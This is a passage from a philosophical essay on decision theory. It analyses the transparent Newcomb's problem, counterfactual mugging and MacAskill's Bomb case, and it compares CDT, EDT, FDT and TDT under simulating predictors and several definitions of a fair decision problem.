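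This gives a CDT agent who cares about the original's money a reason to one-box. If she expects to one-box, she is equally likely to be the copy or the original. If she is the copy, one-boxing gets $1,000,000 for the original, who would otherwise find that box empty and take only the $1,000 beside it. If she is the original, one-boxing loses her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000, and it would be better whenever her credence in being the copy was above 1/1000, almost the same threshold as with an opaque box. If she expects to take both boxes, she can infer from seeing the million that she is the copy, which gives her an even stronger reason to one-box.

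One forum writer read the problem more literally and argued that anyone who sees that a perfect predictor has filled the box must take only that box, which leaves nothing to decide. A commenter replied with a short program in which a two-boxer sees a full box, but only inside the simulation. The two then agreed that "you see a full box" must mean that you or a simulation of you sees one.

Whether the predictor has deceived the copy also depends on the agent. If the agent is a one-boxer, the copy sees in advance what the original will see later, but if she is a two-boxer, the copy sees a million dollars that nobody will ever be able to take. The predictor can't know which kind of agent it has until the copy chooses. It could avoid misleading anybody by announcing that every copy sees a full box, but then no agent who saw a full box could trust that the million was really there, because she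 would know that the predictor shows it to copies whatever they go on to choose.

### Showing the copy an empty box

The predictor could instead show the copy an empty box, and fill the original's box if the copy takes only the empty one. Or it could run two copies, one with a full box and one with an empty box, and fill the original's box only if each copy takes just that box. The table shows what the original wins under each scheme. An agent who "does what she sees predicted" takes only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty.

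| Agent | Copy sees a full box | Copy sees an empty box | One copy sees each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Does what she sees predicted | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Does the opposite of what she sees predicted | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

No predictor that reveals its forecast can be right about the contrary agent in the last row. If the box is full, she takes both boxes, and if it is empty, she takes only the empty one. So the rules of a transparent problem can't guarantee a correct forecast for every agent. Drescher's rule avoids the contradiction because it concerns only what she would do if she saw a full box. She can infer from an empty box that she would have taken both if it had been full, but not that she will take both now.

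The contrary agent does best if the copy sees an empty box. Her copy takes only the empty box, the predictor puts in the million, and the original sees it and takes both. A CDT agent who cares about the original would do the same. If she sees the million, she knows she is the original, because copies see only empty boxes, so she takes both. If she sees an empty box, she may be the copy, and taking only that box makes the predictor fill it for the original. So what an agent should do in the transparent Newcomb's problem depends on what the copy sees, which the problem has to specify.

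### Paying after a lost coin toss

In Drescher's scheme, a copy that takes one box makes what it saw come true for the original. In the problem that Nesov (2009) calls counterfactual mugging, the copy can't do that, because what it is told is how a coin has already landed. The predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. It now tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100.

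Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent had never heard of the game, so she couldn't commit in advance. She won't meet the predictor again. The coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed heads in almost none of them.

*Omega lies* points out that when the coin lands heads, a predictor that simulates has to tell the copy that it landed tails. Nesov stipulates that the predictor is absolutely honest, so either it doesn't simulate or it is honest only with originals. It could instead tell both the original and the copy something true: "Either the coin landed tails and I want $100 from you, or it landed heads and I am simulating you to see whether you would pay." But an agent who hears this doesn't know that she has lost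 the toss, and that knowledge was what made paying seem absurd.

Suppose the agent follows CDT, cares about the original's money and has credence q that she is the copy. If she is, paying causes the original to receive $10,000. If she is the original, paying costs $100. She should therefore pay if

$$q \times 10{,}000 > (1-q) \times 100,$$

which is true whenever q is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. If the predictor runs a copy only after heads, exactly one agent hears "tails" however the coin lands. Her credence is then 1/2 under both self-sampling and self-indication, and paying is worth $4,950, the same as in Nesov's calculation before the toss.

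The predictor might run the copy before it tosses the coin. She could then be a copy before the coin lands heads, a copy before it lands tails, or the original after tails. Her choice makes no difference in the second case. Under self-sampling, the three cases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so paying is worth $4,975. Under self-indication, each has a probability of 1/3, so paying is worth $3,300.

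CDT's recommendation doesn't always match the advance calculation, however. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 after tails and gives $100 after heads, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. After heads it runs two copies and gives the $100 only if both would pay. Under self-indication, the agent's credence that she is a copy is 2/3. If she expects the other copy to pay, she calculates that paying is worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33. Refusing is also stable, as two-boxing was when both copies had to one-box.

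A commenter under Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. Somebody replied that once the first predictor has appeared, it certainly exists, while No-mega almost certainly doesn't. That reply is weaker if No-mega simulates people. To find out whether an agent would refuse, No-mega would have to show a copy of her the first predictor asking for $100. So an agent can't treat meeting that predictor as evidence against No-mega. If she thinks she is more likely to be No-mega's copy than the first predictor's, she should refuse.

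Another commenter made the game symmetric. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. A simulating predictor still has to tell the copy the wrong result every time, but the agent can no longer lose the toss.

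If the predictor makes no copy, a CDT agent refuses to pay in Nesov's game, and the only remaining argument for paying is that it is the best policy to adopt in advance. To illustrate that argument with a more ordinary case, one of Nesov's readers imagined a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed Bob his $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But others pointed out that you also have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and that he might have given the prize even to someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

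### A note about a bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case called Bomb. The agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and nothing there if it took Left. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

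According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left because, if her algorithm were to output Left, the simulation would have output Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. CDT and EDT agents take Right. MacAskill thinks FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic principle that an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff.

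MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter under his post notes that this can change what the agent should do. If the copy saw two empty boxes and no note, it took Left, as anybody would, so the predictor had no reason to put a bomb there. An original who sees a bomb is therefore in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor made a mistake. Her taking Right doesn't affect the prediction, and the logical decision theories agree that she should take it.

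The predictor also can't work out beforehand which note the original will find, because that depends on the prediction. She has to use a rule to decide what the copy sees, as Drescher's predictor does. If the agent might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right, there are eight possible policies instead of two. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. But even if they do, the predictor must give the function a particular note as input to learn what the agent would do after reading it.

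MacAskill's objection therefore needs a copy that sees the bomb and reads the note. Much of what it sees is false. The predictor isn't dead, since she is running the simulation, and she hasn't yet made the prediction that the note describes. If the copy takes Left, she won't put a bomb there.

### Whether the note is addressed to a copy

Suppose the copy always sees the bomb and the note. An agent who would take Left anyway burns to death in one case in a trillion trillion, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent who would take Right almost always pays $100. Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars.

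The decision theorist Abram Demski bases a reply on this in the comments on MacAskill's post. He compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and complains that the bet was irrational. He thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge policies by the probabilities in that fuller description. MacAskill objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since learned that she prefers hummus, shouldn't choose avocado because of what she once believed. Demski answers that even by her earlier beliefs, the best policy was to choose whichever she turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't show why someone looking at a bomb should care about a policy's average results.

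Another commenter replies instead that the agent should take Left because she is almost certainly a simulation. But she is almost certainly a simulation only if she would take Left, since her copy then always sees the bomb and her original almost never does. If she would take Right, both see it, and she is as likely to be the original as the copy.

A CDT agent who cares about the original therefore has two stable policies. If she expects to take Right, switching to Left would save the original $100 if she is the copy but kill her if she is the original, so she stays with Right. If she expects to take Left, she is almost certainly the copy. Switching to Right would then make the predictor plant a bomb, and the original would still take Left, so she stays with Left.

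Like the causal argument for one-boxing, the reply depends on what the copy wants. A commenter points out that an agent who cares only about whichever individual she is gains nothing by taking Left if she is the copy, and burns if she is the original. The same commenter thinks this version of Bomb works as an argument against applying UDT to human beings, because UDT evaluates whole histories of the world and doesn't allow for a preference about which person in them one is. Someone replied that even a selfish agent would want to commit to taking Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter answered that she didn't make that commitment, and it is hard to say why she should now act as if she had.

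### Stipulating that the agent is the original

A critic of FDT can reply by stipulating that the agent in Bomb knows she is the original. Whether this helps depends on how she knows it.

The original might have evidence that her copy didn't have, such as a second note that the predictor never shows to copies. In that case, the predictor has learned only what she would do without the second note. An FDT agent can adopt the policy of taking Left if she has read only the first note and Right if she has read both. Her copy takes Left, so there is almost never a bomb. If the predictor puts one there by mistake, the original reads both notes and pays $100 to survive. FDT gives her no reason to ignore the second note and risk knowingly burning to death.

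If the copy reads the second note too, the note is false for the copy, and the original can't rely on it alone. She might still know that she is the original if a real person can have better evidence than a simulated person who notices no difference, as on the views of evidence that Weatherson described. MacAskill's objection then applies fully. The agent knows that the bomb is real, and under FDT she still takes Left, because a copy with the same apparent evidence chooses as she does. But the copy would feel the same certainty. Among agents who take Left, almost everyone who felt certain of being the original on seeing the bomb would be wrong.

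Finally, the agent might know that she isn't a copy because the predictor never made a conscious one. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a nearly perfect predictor would have to make one. Like Aaronson, he thinks such a predictor has to simulate the person's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalism holds, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell its experience from a real person's.

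A predictor doesn't have to simulate somebody who follows a simple known rule, such as never picking up a live bomb. Suppose MacAskill's predictor deduced from the agent's principles what she would do on reading the note. Then there is no copy, and the agent can know that the note is addressed to her. Under FDT she should still take Left, because FDT treats deduction like simulation. Defenders of that choice can no longer say that she may be a simulation, so they have to rely on Demski's argument about the best policy.

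One commenter suspects that much of the case's persuasive force comes from its horror, since most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the predictor's error rate to 1%. Always taking Left then costs $10 on average, while taking Right whenever the fine is in Left costs $99. An agent who sees the fine in Left and takes that box still violates Guaranteed Payoffs. But so does a hitchhiker who pays the driver after reaching town, and so does an agent who knows that she is the original, sees the million and leaves the thousand behind.

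## What makes a decision problem fair

One-boxers usually end up much richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and defenders of logical decision theories cite results like this as evidence for their theories. But such results support a theory only if its followers did better because of what they chose, rather than because the problem favoured them for some other reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a bad rule, but a predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows it and punish everyone else. The wealth of its followers wouldn't show that anybody should decide alphabetically. Two-boxers think the wealth of one-boxers likewise doesn't show that anybody should take one box.

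### The two-boxer's reply

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers for two-boxers that they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", so there was no million for them to take when they chose. He quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that someone who predicts behaviour well enough can choose to make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because two-boxers don't believe that the choice causes the reward.

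*Timeless Decision Theory* quotes the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 version of this reply. Rachel takes a sure thousand dollars, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses. But she isn't that sort of person and the psychologist knew it, so a thousand dollars was the most she could get. When Rachel wishes she were like Irene, she wants Irene's options, but that doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice.

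Lewis didn't think that one-boxers had to accept the reply. He looked for an argument that a predictor can openly enrich the irrational whichever theory of rationality is true, and found that the obvious one fails. Suppose a predictor announces that it will fill the opaque box if and only if it foresees the choice that is irrational according to EDT. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is the better choice by EDT exactly when

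$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) > P(\text{full} \mid \text{both boxes}) + 0.001.$$

A reliable predictor can't follow a policy of filling the box only for people who will choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If one-boxing were irrational, the box would almost certainly be full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers, which would make one-boxing rational. Two-boxing can't be the irrational choice either, for the same reason. If EDT were indifferent, the predictor would never fill the box, so two-boxing would be better by $1,000 and EDT wouldn't be indifferent. Someone who follows EDT can always say that a choice is rational if it foreseeably goes with great wealth. Lewis calls the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that comparing winnings can't settle whether CDT is right.

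EDT agents sometimes have to defend their smaller winnings the same way two-boxers do. In the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who takes both boxes, tells the one-boxer Erica that it isn't fair to compare their winnings, because "you had more money in front of you". She then reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. In that game EDT agents take both boxes and usually find one of them empty, while people who would leave the thousand usually get the million. Erica can explain why those people are richer only by saying, as Chloe did, that they had more money in front of them. An FDT agent doesn't have this problem, because she would leave the thousand in both games.

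### Equal opportunity

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), tries to identify what is unfair about the comparison. In a game he calls Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Each month blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, although he leaves $1,000 behind every month. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, one-boxers are rich because people with that property usually find a full box.

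Wells holds that winnings are good evidence of rationality only if the players had an equal opportunity to succeed, which requires that their circumstances not differ systematically. By circumstances he means the hypotheses K in Lewis's formula for CDT. In an example of his that passes this test, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and a player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000 on average. Dudley's boxes are as good as Watson's, so his losses count against his way of choosing.

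Wells then adds a predictor and a light to this game. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether the player will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and she will take the box for free, and off if the box holds the bill and she will pay. Otherwise it tosses another coin to decide. She can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

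Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, it must hold the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a two-thirds chance that it holds the cheque, which is worth ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667. So she pays. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and taking the box for free loses $4,000, so she pays again. She can foresee that if she looks, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. She therefore gives up $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent does the same, because the output of her decision function can affect the light but not the box. The EDT agent does worse than both, although her box is just as likely to hold the cheque.

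Whether Newcomb's problem is unfair in Wells's sense depends on what counts as an opportunity. Elga's (2020) one-act play *Newcomb University* shows how strange the two-boxer's notion of opportunity can look. Professor Causey puts his finger into every electrical outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. The outlets scan people's brains as they approach. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives anyone who doesn't a slightly worse shock. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody and plays a pleasant tune to anyone who touches it. Causey is better off touching the outlet whatever it predicts, but people who walk past never get shocked.

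A two-boxer can reply that Causey only had a choice between two shocks. Elga notes that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has a different notion of opportunity that blocks this reply. On Ahmed's notion, people have the opportunity to get whatever nearly always goes with one of their possible choices, so Causey could have avoided the shocks and two-boxers could have had the million. Another character in Elga's play, Professor Evidentia, prepares to give a visitor a pointless shock because holding back would be evidence that a machine had given the visitor twenty shocks the week before. The two cases have the same structure, so anyone who finds both professors absurd is probably wrong about one of them.

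The comparison with eye colour is weaker if the predictor runs a copy, because the copy chooses how many boxes to take by the same reasoning as the original, while nobody chooses her eye colour. An agent who may be the copy also can't assume that her choice has no effect on what is in the box.

### What the payoffs may depend on

*Timeless Decision Theory* defines fairness by the step-by-step mechanism that determines what each agent gets, rather than by comparing opportunities. In an action-determined problem, the only facts about the agent that a step can depend on are the actions she has already taken. In a decision-determined problem, a step can also depend on her decision-type, which is the choice she makes in some decision she definitely faces during the problem, even if she hasn't made it yet. Her reasons, genes and decision theory can affect what she gets only through her choice.

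Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box according to a choice the agent hasn't made yet. But Nozick's own version isn't decision-determined, because its predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide at random. The predictor in a decision-determined problem can still make mistakes. If it fills the box for one-boxers 90% of the time, some of them get nothing, even though they all had the same chance of finding the box full.

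A problem is decision-determined only if the outcome depends on the choice alone. It isn't enough that people who made the same choice happened to get the same result. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a different gene, none of whom has tried vaccine B, might be ill for only a day after taking it. If so, the outcome also depends on genes, and the problem isn't decision-determined.

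CDT agents do as well as anyone can on action-determined problems, so a two-boxer might say that only those problems are fair. *Timeless Decision Theory* answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver has no opinion about rationality and only cares whether he will be paid. If he expects the hitchhiker not to pay, he leaves her in the desert, even if she thinks that is unfair. Real people can also guess a little about what others will do, for example from their faces, and treat them accordingly.

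Newcomb's problem is close to action-determined when the predictor uses an exact copy of the agent. If the copy counts as the agent, the predictor fills the box in response to an action the agent has already taken. This fits the earlier result that a CDT agent takes one box if it might be the copy and cares about the original's money.

Yudkowsky and Soares later called a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The first condition helps EDT agents in the smoking lesion case. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so the statistics linking smoking to the lesion can't be accurate for that population. The second condition excludes problems in which a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different dilemma.

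Yudkowsky and Soares also let the outcome of a fair problem depend on what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In one of their cases, a blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish a secret and cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse, so a perfect predictor wouldn't blackmail it. Even if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment 0.09% of the time, refusing would cost $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. By the definition in *Timeless Decision Theory*, this problem isn't decision-determined, because an agent that would refuse may never face the decision that protects it. The same is true of counterfactual mugging and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. So FDT's best results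 against both CDT and EDT come from problems that are fair only under the later, looser definition.

A formal definition treats agents and problems as formulas of logic. Let a and b state which act each of two agents chooses, and let P(a) and P(b) state what each gets. A problem is extensional if

$$(a \leftrightarrow b) \rightarrow \big(P(a) \leftrightarrow P(b)\big),$$

which means that any two agents who choose the same act get the same outcome. The program PROBLEM, described earlier, meets this condition, because it runs the agent and uses only her answer.

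A predictor that fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box does not meet this standard. An idealised agent might one-box if arithmetic is consistent and two-box otherwise. If arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a predictor that reasons only within arithmetic can't prove this, so it leaves her box empty even though she one-boxes. It fills the box for somebody who makes the same choice by a simple rule. So by this standard, a predictor that simulates the agent can be fair where one that relies on proofs is not.

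### Having the same information

None of these definitions requires the agents to know the same things. If an agent could be a copy, fairness may also require that the agents being compared have the same information about their situation, including whether they may be the copy.

Making the same announcement to everyone doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose the predictor tells two players, Ann and Ben, that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if and only if a simulation of Ann takes one box. Both follow CDT, and both want the money for the same hospital. For all Ann knows, she is the simulation, so she takes one box, and so does the simulation. She wins $1,000,000. Ben knows that he isn't Ann, so he takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. Both heard the same true announcement and followed the same theory, but Ben won $1,000 more because of what he knew about himself.

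An agent's knowledge of how she decides can have the same effect as her name. As noted earlier, if the predictor says that its copy follows a particular decision theory, anyone who knows that she follows another can rule out being the copy. If E is the announcement and S is what the agent knows about herself, her credence that she is the copy is

$$P(\text{copy} \mid E, S).$$

Agents who hear the same E can still have different credences because S differs.

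Ann and Ben's game is extensional once the simulation's choice is fixed, because players who make the same choice then get the same amount. So a problem can base payoffs only on choices and still give some agents more information than others. Conversely, payoffs can be unfair even when all the agents have the same information about the rules and know that they aren't copies. For example, a predictor can tell everyone that it leaves the box empty for followers of EDT, whatever they choose.

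It seems better for the criterion to require equal information only between agents who have the same policy. In the transparent problem, an agent who sees the million and would take both boxes can infer that she is the copy, while a one-boxer who sees it can't. Their information differs only because they would choose differently. Ann and Ben's game still fails the revised criterion, because Ben would know that he wasn't the copy even if he always took one box.

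The predictor can choose words that make players' knowledge of themselves irrelevant. If it says that it runs "a simulation of you", or that it simulates whoever is playing, then each player may be the copy, whatever her name or decision theory. This answers the possible objection that different agents can't have the same knowledge of themselves. The table applies the criteria to an ordinary Newcomb's problem, without Nozick's rule about coins, and to a predictor that leaves the box empty for followers of one theory.

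| Criterion | Newcomb's problem | Box always empty for followers of one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, in Wells's sense | Fails | Fails |
| Action-determined | Fails | Fails |
| Decision-determined | Passes | Fails |
| Fair, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense | Passes | Fails |
| Extensional | Passes, if the predictor uses only the agent's choice | Fails |
| Equal information | Passes, if any copy is of whoever is playing | Passes, if everyone knows the rules |

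### Whether winnings can rank theories

Even in a fair problem, it isn't obvious that the theory whose followers win the most is the right one. MacAskill objects that the question of which theory gets the most utility is ambiguous, because it could be about acts or about ways of deciding. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a related point with a demon who scans people's brains and tortures those who are rational enough. Being less rational would be useful in this case, but that doesn't make irrational acts rational.

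Defenders of FDT can dismiss the demon, because it punishes people for how they think, but they can't dismiss Bomb so easily. *Timeless Decision Theory* gives a better reply, which is that a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem and cares only about money would change her own decision procedure so that she takes one box. It is awkward for a theory of rational choice if its followers would choose to stop following it. But Joyce's Rachel could say that she wants Irene's disposition for the same reason she wants Irene's options. Yudkowsky claims only that CDT's followers would wish they decided differently, not that he has shown CDT to be irrational.

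Schwarz, who rejects the comparison of average winnings in the transparent problem, also denies that FDT agents always do better. In one of his examples, a man must decide whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended having no children, he might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he ends up miserable. A CDT agent with the same father would also exist, but would stay childless and be better off.

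Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Schwarz's example isn't fair, because the man's existence depends on what his father did and not only on his own behaviour. But that would make Newcomb's problem unfair too, since what the original finds in the box depends on what the copy did. A better reply is that the predictor copies whoever is playing, so the copy follows the same decision theory as the player, whereas the father in Schwarz's example follows FDT whichever theory his son follows.

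## Problems that simulate one named decision theory

In Schwarz's example, the son's fate depends on what a follower of FDT once chose, whichever theory the son himself follows. A predictor can create a similar situation with boxes by always simulating a follower of the same theory, no matter who is playing. In May 2012 a forum writer called drnickbone opened the thread *Problematic Problems for TDT* with two such problems. In both, Yudkowsky's TDT does worse than CDT, even though it ought to do better against predictors and the winnings seem to depend only on which boxes the players take.

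### Two problems that TDT loses

In Problem 1, the predictor offers the usual two boxes, a visible one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. It says that before the player came in, it simulated this problem as presented to an agent who follows TDT. If the simulated agent took only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the player's opaque box, and if the agent took both, the predictor left it empty. The predictor doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

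A TDT player treats her choice and the simulated agent's choice as a single output. If that output is one box she wins $1,000,000, and if it is two boxes she wins $1,000, so she takes one box. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the opaque box therefore holds the million, so she takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000. An EDT player does the same, because once she has deduced that the opaque box is full, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. The predictor can widen the gap by putting more in the visible box. If it holds $999,000, TDT players still leave it behind and win $1,000,000, while CDT players win $1,999,000.

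In Problem 2 there are ten numbered boxes. One holds $1,000,000, and the player may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing this problem many times, and has put the money in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied for last place, it chose the one with the lowest number. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities with which a TDT agent takes each box. Her chance of winning is then the smallest of them:

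$$P(\text{win}) = \min(p_1, \dots, p_{10}) \le \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 1/10, so the best the TDT player can do is choose each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time. A CDT player can work this out, so she takes box 1 and always finds the money. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player's chance falls to 0.1%, while the CDT player still always finds it.

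The CDT player's advantage in Problem 2 depends on the rule for ties. If the predictor broke ties at random, nobody could deduce where the money was, and everyone would win 10% of the time. The result would be similar if the predictor could only estimate the probabilities from a sample of choices, because which box was chosen least often would depend on chance. When a commenter suggested limiting the predictor to samples, drnickbone replied that it could still treat the boxes as tied if their frequencies didn't differ significantly after, say, a billion runs.

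### What only the TDT player doesn't know

One early reply in *Problematic Problems for TDT* was that anyone can make a theory lose by writing its name into the problem, as with the predictor that rewards people for choosing alphabetically. drnickbone had already distinguished Problem 1 from Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the player follows TDT. In Problem 1, the predictor never examines the player. Once the simulation is over, the amount a player gets depends only on whether they take one box or two. Problem 1 is therefore extensional in the sense defined earlier, yet it "acts like an unfair test", as one commenter put it.

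The most convincing diagnosis in the thread is that every player except one who follows TDT knows she isn't the simulated agent. A CDT player who hears that the predictor simulated a follower of TDT can conclude that she is the original, because she doesn't follow TDT, and that her choice comes too late to affect the box. A TDT player who hears the same words can't rule out being the copy. If the predictor runs one simulation, her credence that she is the copy should be 1/2, while the CDT player's is zero.

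This is the game of Ann and Ben again, with theories named instead of players. Whether the TDT player can tell that she isn't the copy doesn't depend on how many boxes she would take. A CDT player who resolved to take one box would still know that she wasn't the copy. So Problem 1 fails the requirement that agents with the same policy have the same information.

A truthful announcement doesn't correct this. The predictor can avoid lying to the simulated agent by describing both roles in the third person: "This game involves a player and a simulated agent who follows TDT. The player's opaque box gets the million if and only if the simulated agent takes one box." This is true whichever agent hears it. But a CDT player can still tell that she isn't the simulated agent, while a TDT player can't. The disclaimer "You may be one of my simulations" has the same weakness, because the CDT player knows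 it doesn't apply to her. To put the players on equal terms, the predictor would have to conceal which theory the simulated agent follows, or simulate whoever was playing.

Another commenter tried to define fairness so that Problem 1 would be unfair. Under this definition, a player who chooses by tossing a coin, whose result the predictor can foresee, should get the same for each choice as if she had reached it by her usual reasoning. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because the predictor foresees the choice either way. Problem 1 is unfair because a TDT player who takes both boxes on a coin toss wins $1,001,000, since the simulated agent has still taken one box. If TDT's own reasoning had led her to take both, she would win only $1,000. The commenter soon gave up this definition because it gives the wrong answer when another player's choice depends on whether you are predicting it,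 as can happen in the prisoner's dilemma.

Someone else argued that TDT doesn't lose if the predictor pays the simulated agents too. In Problem 1, the two TDT agents then win $2,000,000 between them, against $1,001,000 for the lone CDT player. In Problem 2, there are at least eleven TDT agents (ten simulations and the player), each with a 10% chance of winning $1,000,000, so together they win at least $1,100,000 on average. But the predictor can truthfully tell every agent, simulated or not, that it pays only the original. If only the original's winnings count, TDT does lose.

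### Whether the simulated agent faces a different problem

Several commenters thought that a TDT player should also take both boxes in Problem 1, and box 1 in Problem 2. One of them argued that the simulated agent and the player face different problems, so TDT can recommend a different choice in each. The simulated agent should take one box because its choice decides whether the predictor puts in the million. By the time the player chooses, the million is already there. Another commenter made the same argument in terms of information. The player can work out what an agent with only the simulated agent's information would choose, add that to her own information, and then decide.

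This argument works if the predictor tells the two agents different things. Suppose the predictor told the simulated agent that it faced an ordinary Newcomb's problem, and tells the player so. A TDT player then knows she isn't the simulated agent, because that agent was never told about any simulation. She deduces that the simulated agent took one box, so she takes both and wins $1,001,000, like everybody else.

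In Problem 1, however, the simulated agent hears exactly what the player hears. If a TDT player accepts the argument and takes both boxes, the simulated agent does too, and the predictor leaves the box empty. Only the player chooses after the predictor has filled the box, but an agent can make her choice depend on that difference only if she can detect it. Neither agent can, so TDT gives both the same recommendation after this announcement.

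The commenter who had defended the argument at greatest length eventually accepted this reply and decided that TDT players take one box because that is the only way they can get the million. The commenter then called the problem unfair.

### Telling the player from the simulated agent

A TDT player could win as much as anyone if something harmless distinguished her from the simulated agent. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment in the source code, which gives the program's name and has no effect when the program runs. The predictor announces that it simulated Alice and shows the players her code, which each can compare with its own. Alice sees that the code matches hers, so she has to take one box. Bob sees Alice's name instead of his own, concludes that he isn't the simulated agent, and takes both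 boxes for $1,001,000.

This could lead to worse outcomes in other games. Two TDT agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each regards the other's choice as linked to its own. If Bob can use his name to show that his choice is separate from Alice's, each has a reason to betray the other. drnickbone worried that TDT's followers would become "CliqueBots", which cooperate only with exact clones of themselves.

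The commenter who invented Alice and Bob thought a well-designed program could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each program can describe its opponent as "identical to me except for the name". Both then have the same input and make the same choice, and they do better if they both cooperate. In Problem 1 their inputs differ, because the simulated Alice faces a problem built around a program with her own name, while Bob faces one built around a program with a different name. A second commenter objected that Bob reads the same code in both games and can't treat it as equivalent to his own in only one of them, but eventually agreed. Bob has to consider both whether Alice reasons as he does and whether she is in the same situation. She is in the prisoner's dilemma, where each is reasoning about the other, but not in Problem 1, where she is reasoning about another Alice.

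This seems right for these two games, but it doesn't settle in general which differences separate two agents. Another commenter imagines one version of TDT that first converts every dollar amount into yen, and another that behaves unusually only if there is a walrus nearby. Both would choose as TDT does in Problem 1, so it is doubtful that agents following them should treat their choices as separate from the simulated agent's. To be certain, an agent would have to prove that two programs must make the same choice without first working out what either chooses. The commenter thinks this would be extremely hard in general.

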